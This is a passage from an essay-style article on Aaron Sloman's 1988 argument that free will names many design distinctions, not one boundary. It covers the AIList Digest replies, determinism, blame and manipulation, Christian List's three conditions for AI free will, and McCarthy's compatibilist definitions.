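That is a sensible rule for an AI mailing list, but it can't dispose of the question for everyone. Courts still need the concept of guilt, even though it doesn't help anyone build a program either.

In the same issue, T. William Wells quoted Bob Argyle's claim that we either have free will or we don't, and that after 3,000 years of talk it was time to find out. Wells replied that philosophers are debating what "free will" means, and that once they settle this, it is generally obvious whether we have it. He and Sloman agreed that more data won't answer the question, but Wells expected a definition to settle it, whereas Sloman thought there were many possible definitions and no fact about which was right.

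Herman Rubin replied to the essay with a single argument that he remembered from another newsgroup. As AIList Digest printed it, the argument was that we should behave as if we have free will whether or not we do, "because if we don't, it doesn't matter". This attracted more attention than the essay had. AIList Digest (1988), volume 8, issue 6, contains nine messages from July with Sloman's subject line, all about Rubin's argument or replies to it.

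Jeff Dalton objected that if it doesn't matter whether we have free will, we will do just as well to behave as if we have none. Mark Biggar used game theory to reply that believing in free will can never turn out worse than disbelieving in it. If we have free will, belief is right and disbelief is wrong, and if we don't, neither does any harm. This argument is valid if nothing matters when there is no free will, but that seems false. Suppose nobody has free will, and a judge who behaves as if people do gives the café thief five years in prison because he thinks the thief deserves them. Perhaps the judge couldn't have done otherwise, but the five years still matter to the thief.

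Rubin's argument also relies on assumption (A). Someone who is free(1) but not free(2) can't follow the advice to behave as if he has free will until he knows which kind of free will is meant. Nobody in the July thread mentioned this, or any of Sloman's distinctions. By the end of the month the subject line had become "How to dispose of naive science types", and people were arguing about whether an unprovable theory can be useful.

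The essay has received little published discussion. The website for Schick and Vaughn's textbook *Doing Philosophy* directed students to it, listing it beside an article by McCarthy under the heading "Free Androids: Could a computer have free will?" In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2024), the philosopher Christian List discusses the few earlier works he knows on the subject and cites neither Sloman nor McCarthy.

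Stan Franklin's *Artificial Minds* (1995) introduced general readers to the kind of research Sloman wanted. Jocelyn Paine reviewed it in "We have the technology" (Times Higher Education, 1996). According to the review, Franklin favours the view that a mind is a collection of autonomous, specialised modules with no global controller. Sloman distinguishes agents with a single executive from agents whose subsystems generate their own goals, and Franklin's view resembles the second kind. Paine mentions neither Sloman nor free will, so the resemblance isn't evidence that the essay influenced Franklin.

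### Determinism

An incompatibilist could accept everything Sloman says about design, including all twelve distinctions, and still hold that if determinism is true, no agent on either side of any of them is free. Sloman doesn't argue in the essay that freedom is compatible with determinism.

She can also offer a well-defined line. Gene Ward Smith suggested in the July thread that an agent has free will if no function from its possible internal and external states determines what it will do, so that even a complete description of the agent and its surroundings would leave its behaviour open. Smith admitted that the definition has problems and that it is hard to test for the absence of a function. But it draws a single line, and finding many smaller distinctions between designs does not refute it.

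Sloman had discussed determinism in his 1974 paper, *Physicalism and the Bogey of Determinism*. There he considers the thesis that all physical behaviour of human bodies conforms to current physics, which allows for some chance. He imagines a robot whose speed and direction depend partly on switches triggered by radiation from a lump of uranium. Nobody could fully predict its movements, though it would break no physical law. He doubts that much human behaviour depends on such processes, since people would then be far less reliable than they are.

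By Smith's definition this robot has free will, a result Cugini had objected to on AIList. An incompatibilist can avoid this result by also requiring the agent to be the source of its choice. She then has to explain what being the source involves, and the line she draws is less clear than Smith's.

Sloman also argues that physics could explain all our movements without explaining all our actions. A man walking to the door could make the same movements whether he is leaving or doing an exercise his physiotherapist recommended. To tell which, we have to interpret the movements, partly by considering what he thinks he is doing. Physics contains no rules for interpreting movements as actions, so a complete physical explanation of the movements wouldn't by itself explain why he left.

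This should reassure people who fear that physics would make it pointless to talk about beliefs and desires. It doesn't help much with the café thief, since earlier events could have fixed both the movement of his hand and the brain states that made him think of it as taking a wallet.

David West gave a more direct reply in AIList Digest (1988), volume 8, issue 34. He described a robot that always chooses the action with the highest estimated utility. Its decision is determined, and it lacks only the freedom to choose something it considers worse, which West thought wasn't worth exercising. If the result surprises the robot, it updates its models and may choose differently next time. West supposed that if the robot thought about its situation, it would feel nothing stopping it from doing the obviously correct thing and would conclude that it had free will.

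Barry Kort thought a deterministic robot would decide to acquire a random number generator for games like rock, paper, scissors, where it has no knowledge to base its choice on. Whether an agent has such a generator would be a good thirteenth distinction for Sloman's list, but it isn't what incompatibilists are asking for. The robot only needs to keep its opponent from guessing its next move, and a deterministic program with a secret starting number could do that.

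Sloman later took a harder line in *Four Concepts of Freewill*, whose subtitle describes two of the four as incoherent. He never says this of free(1), free(2) and the rest. If he was right in 1974 that any coherent notion of free will depends on determinism, then a notion that requires determinism to be false must be incoherent, and the incompatibilist's line would mark no distinction. Sloman needs an argument like this in 1988, because without it he has shown only that *design* supplies no single boundary.

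The abstract of *Four Concepts of Freewill* adds a fifth notion, the freedom to do what the rules of a game, a legal system or a moral code allow. Sloman notes that people constantly do what they aren't free to do in this sense, since a law can forbid something without anyone enforcing it. This kind of freedom doesn't depend on the agent's design. A driver loses the freedom to park outside her house when the council paints a yellow line there, though her mind works as it did before.

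### Blame and manipulation

A court has to convict or acquit the café thief, and it can't do this by finding that he is free(3) but not free(7). List points out that judges already make yes-or-no distinctions, for example between someone who plans a crime and someone who causes harm while sleepwalking.

A court can make a yes-or-no decision without a natural boundary. Many countries let people vote at eighteen, though nobody supposes that minds change suddenly on that birthday. Courts could choose whichever capacities matter for the case, and to some extent they do. In *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, McCarthy (2002) says the old rule excusing a defendant who couldn't understand the nature and consequences of his act is essentially his own criterion for free will, which is whether an agent considers the consequences of alternative actions. A court deciding whether a contract is valid might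 care more about whether anyone threatened the person who signed it.

If punishment is meant to change behaviour, a judge should want to know about just the distinctions Sloman draws. Kort had remarked on AIList in May that a child may spank a machine that misbehaves, but adults know it needs repair. Criticism may improve an agent whose motives respond to disapproval. If an agent's motive generators never change, the only options are to rebuild it, restrain it or give it reasons to act differently.

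Basic desert is harder to accommodate. If the thief deserves five years in prison, that is supposed to be true wherever legislators found it convenient to draw a line. Desert could come in degrees, with less free agents deserving less blame, but Sloman's view implies that there is often no fact about which of two agents is freer overall. In those cases, there may be no fact about which of them deserves more blame. He could accept this and give up basic desert, but that would be a large change to ordinary morality, and he doesn't argue for it.

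Another problem is that two agents can have identical designs but different histories. Suppose Clara has become ruthlessly ambitious over thirty years. Last night a surgeon secretly altered Dora's brain so that her motives, and all the mechanisms behind them, match Clara's. Today each of them defrauds a client. Most people would probably blame Clara more, but the two women are alike on all twelve of Sloman's distinctions, because his list covers the ways an agent's motives can change and not what actually changed them.

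Sloman could appeal to his account of the everyday phrase "of my own free will", since people presumably use it to rule out influences such as secret brain surgery. He could then distinguish many kinds of history, as he did with designs. Hypnosis, cults, propaganda, advertising and strict parents all lie between Dora's surgery and an ordinary childhood, and it would be surprising if one sharp line separated the influences that excuse people from those that don't.

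I think this preserves his claim that there is no single boundary but weakens his advice to study designs instead, since nobody could learn from Dora's design that she deserves more sympathy than Clara. An incompatibilist can also still ask why Clara is to blame at all, if her genes and upbringing fixed her motives as surely as the surgeon fixed Dora's.

### Christian List's three conditions

List thinks that one test will do. He proposes that an entity has free will if and only if it meets three conditions:

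- **Intentional agency:** it can pursue goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities:** it sometimes has different courses of action open to it.
- **Causal control:** its beliefs, desires or intentions make the difference to what it does.

For example, a committee member who raises her arm to vote has causal control if she wouldn't have raised it without the intention to vote yes, and would still have raised it with that intention in similar circumstances. A reflex doesn't depend on an intention in this way.

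List decides whether an AI system meets the conditions by asking how we can best explain what it does, a method he borrows from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. If the best explanation treats the system as an agent choosing between options in pursuit of its goals, that is good reason to think it has free will. List considers this a real possibility for AI systems. He cites Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark's finding that individual neurons in language models encode coordinates in space and time, which suggests that the models represent the world. He also mentions contrary evidence, such as models that give inconsistent answers to different prompts and so may lack stable beliefs.

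List doesn't think deterministic algorithms rule out alternative possibilities. Suppose a delivery robot can go round a pond on either side. Many different electronic states could underlie the same beliefs and goals, and some would send it left and others right. Its exact electronic state settles which way it goes, but its beliefs and goals leave both routes open. List holds that free will requires options to be open only at the level of beliefs and goals. An incompatibilist will reply that if the robot went left, its electronic state meant it was never going to go right. They disagree about whether the description in terms of beliefs and goals captures a real possibility or merely leaves out the facts that exclude it.

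List's test is a serious challenge to Sloman because it isn't an arbitrary combination of features, but its boundary is less definite than it looks. List denies that a chess computer has free will, since we can explain its behaviour equally well by treating it as a device that maps each position to a move. He says a system might qualify if it were so complex that such explanations were practically infeasible, but what is feasible depends on who is explaining. McCarthy (2000) imagines superhuman Martians who could work out a chess program's next move from its electronics, while a human player could only rule out the obvious blunders. If feasibility decided the matter, a complicated program might have free will by our standards but not by the Martians'.

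List can avoid this because he allows that a good explanation may only indicate real capacities, just as a driving licence indicates that someone can drive but doesn't give them the ability. But then we need to know which capacities it indicates and how much of each is enough, which requires something like Sloman's list.

### Why McCarthy kept the term

McCarthy shared Sloman's interest in design. In *Free will and determinism*, a 1984 letter to the AI researcher Don Perlis, he had written that the issue for AI was what attitude to build into a robot about its own free will. In July 1988 he complained on AIList that almost all the discussion was too vague to be useful. He wanted to know whether a deterministic robot could learn by reasoning that it could have acted differently and got a better result.

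Sloman asks how we should classify agents, but McCarthy asks what an agent needs to believe about itself, which gives a reason to keep the concept of free will that Sloman doesn't consider. A robot that pays too much for a flight may do better next time if it can recognise that it could have booked yesterday. Sloman could reply that the robot needs the word "can" but not the term "free will".

In a 2000 paper, McCarthy defines "can" exactly. He treats the world as a system of connected machines. One machine can bring about a result if some sequence of its outputs would do so, whether or not it will actually produce that sequence. In his example, three machines start in state 0. The first sends the second a 2, and the second goes to state 2. If the first had sent a 1, the second would have gone to state 1. So the first machine can put the second in state 1 but won't, even though the whole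 system is deterministic.

What a person can do depends on where we draw the boundary of the agent. If a person's outputs are the movements of his joints, he can jump over a building, because some sequence of movements would get him over it. If they are nerve signals to his muscles, he can't jump over the building, but he can ride a unicycle even if he has never learned. If they are decisions that the rest of his brain has to carry out, he can't dial a telephone number he doesn't know. McCarthy says we shouldn't look for a single best notion of "can". This is awkward for List because his second condition is about what an agent can do.

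In the 2002 paper, McCarthy studied one simple kind of free will. An agent has it if it works out the consequences of alternative actions and then does what leads to the result it prefers. This depends partly on how the agent decides, so a noughts and crosses program that compares possible moves has this kind of free will, while one that looks up each position in a table doesn't, even if they play identically.

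He also proposed an experiment with apes. An ape would move a lever to send a prize bouncing past six baffles, each set in one of two positions, and the prize would go either to the ape or to a rival. The ape would train on 32 of the 64 possible combinations. If it then handled the remaining 32 correctly from the start, that would be good evidence that it could predict the prize's path.

List and McCarthy disagree about both animals and chess programs. List says that humans and other complex animals have free will and that a simple chess computer doesn't. McCarthy says that chess programs have it and that almost no animals do, though he accepts that apes might be an exception. Both are compatibilists with reasonably clear definitions, so their disagreement is good evidence for Sloman's claim that the ordinary concept of free will loosely fits several different distinctions but fits none exactly.

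Clara and Dora meet both definitions, but neither definition settles who deserves blame. List thinks responsibility also requires a capacity for moral thought, and McCarthy says that praise and blame need more structure than his simple theory provides.
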